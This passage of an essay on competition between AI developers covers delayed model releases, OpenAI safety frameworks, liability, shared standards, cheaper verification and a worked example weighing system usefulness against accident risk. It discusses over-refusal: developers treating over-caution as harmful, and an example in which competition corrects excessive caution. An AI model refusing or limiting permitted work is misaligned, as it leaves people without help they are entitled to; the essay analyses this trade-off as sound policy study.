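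Later that month, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns, as Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for every stage of a model's life, including sandboxes during research and close monitoring of internal use.

These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race, in which nobody ever slows down. They came after serious incidents, though, and two weeks is not long. They show that a developer can accept delays when the danger is visible and its main rival is slowing down at about the same time, but not what it would do if it had to give up a third of its completed jobs permanently, as the wide developer does.

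Developers also point out that refusing to help has downsides. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 treats over-caution as a real risk and failing to help as usually harmful. Ammann makes a similar point about whole industries, which lose out when security fails and also when they don't trust useful AI enough to adopt it. Developers are right to count the harm from inaction this way, but a company loosening its safeguards for profit would want to say the same thing, so the statement alone doesn't show a company's motives.

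### Liability, standards and cheaper verification

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, raises the share of an accident's cost that developers bear. In the example, once that share passes 45%, wide sets become the better choice whatever the rival does. But a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident costs 2,000 and the developer is worth 300, its share is at most 15%, and both developers would still prefer narrow sets. Victims also have to show who caused the accident. If they succeed half the time, a nominal share of 80% is effectively 40%. Compulsory insurance would help cover harm that developers can't afford to pay for, and the detailed records that guaranteed safe designs require would help victims prove who was responsible.

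Common standards work best where developers would gain from restraint. At 40%, publishing a standard and checking that both developers follow it might be enough. At 25%, someone has to enforce it, and at 5% the developers would write a bad one. OpenAI has said that it will work on industry standards with or without government support, and that it wants international rules on when development should slow or stop. That fits a company that would accept limits if its rivals had to. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed shared safety standards as AI becomes more capable. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. The standard for automated driving also left its most important numbers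 open.

OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that it will be difficult to make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Even less rigorous documents could make it easier to see when a company has changed an assumption. Some of the common minimum is already law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's rules and the European Union's code of practice.

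Easier verification is the most attractive remedy because it doesn't require anyone to give up profit. Suppose better proofs let the system with wide sets complete 91% of its jobs at the same low risk. Customers would then choose it over a narrow rival for every job, and both developers would choose wide sets even if they paid for none of the harm. Raising the completion rate from 60% to only 85% would change nothing in this example, because the narrow system would still be more useful. Real customers would respond more gradually.

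Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed safe methods could lower costs because developers pay much of the cost only once. If testing costs 10 for each new system, while a specification and verifier cost 50 to build and 2 for each use, verification is cheaper in total from the seventh system on. This is plausible for software, where many programs need the same security properties, but less so where each new use needs its own model of the people involved.

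The pressure to narrow an uncertainty set can sometimes benefit society. In the example, narrow sets are worse for society because they make accidents ten times as likely. If they only doubled the risk, to 0.0002, the jobs would still bring in 900 but accidents would cost 400, for a gain of 500 instead of the 400 from wider sets. Competition would then be correcting excessive caution. This holds as long as the risk with narrow sets stays below 0.00025, where the two gains are equal.

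Customers can see within days that a system completes 90% of its jobs instead of 60%, but they can't easily see its accident risk. If the risk is 0.0002 per job, the chance of completing 1,000 jobs without an accident is about 82%. If it is 0.001, the chance is still 37%, so a clean record over those jobs is weak evidence of whether the developer removed needless caution or a real safeguard. Ruling out the higher risk with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 jobs without an accident, and a system with that risk would cause three accidents on average over that many jobs.
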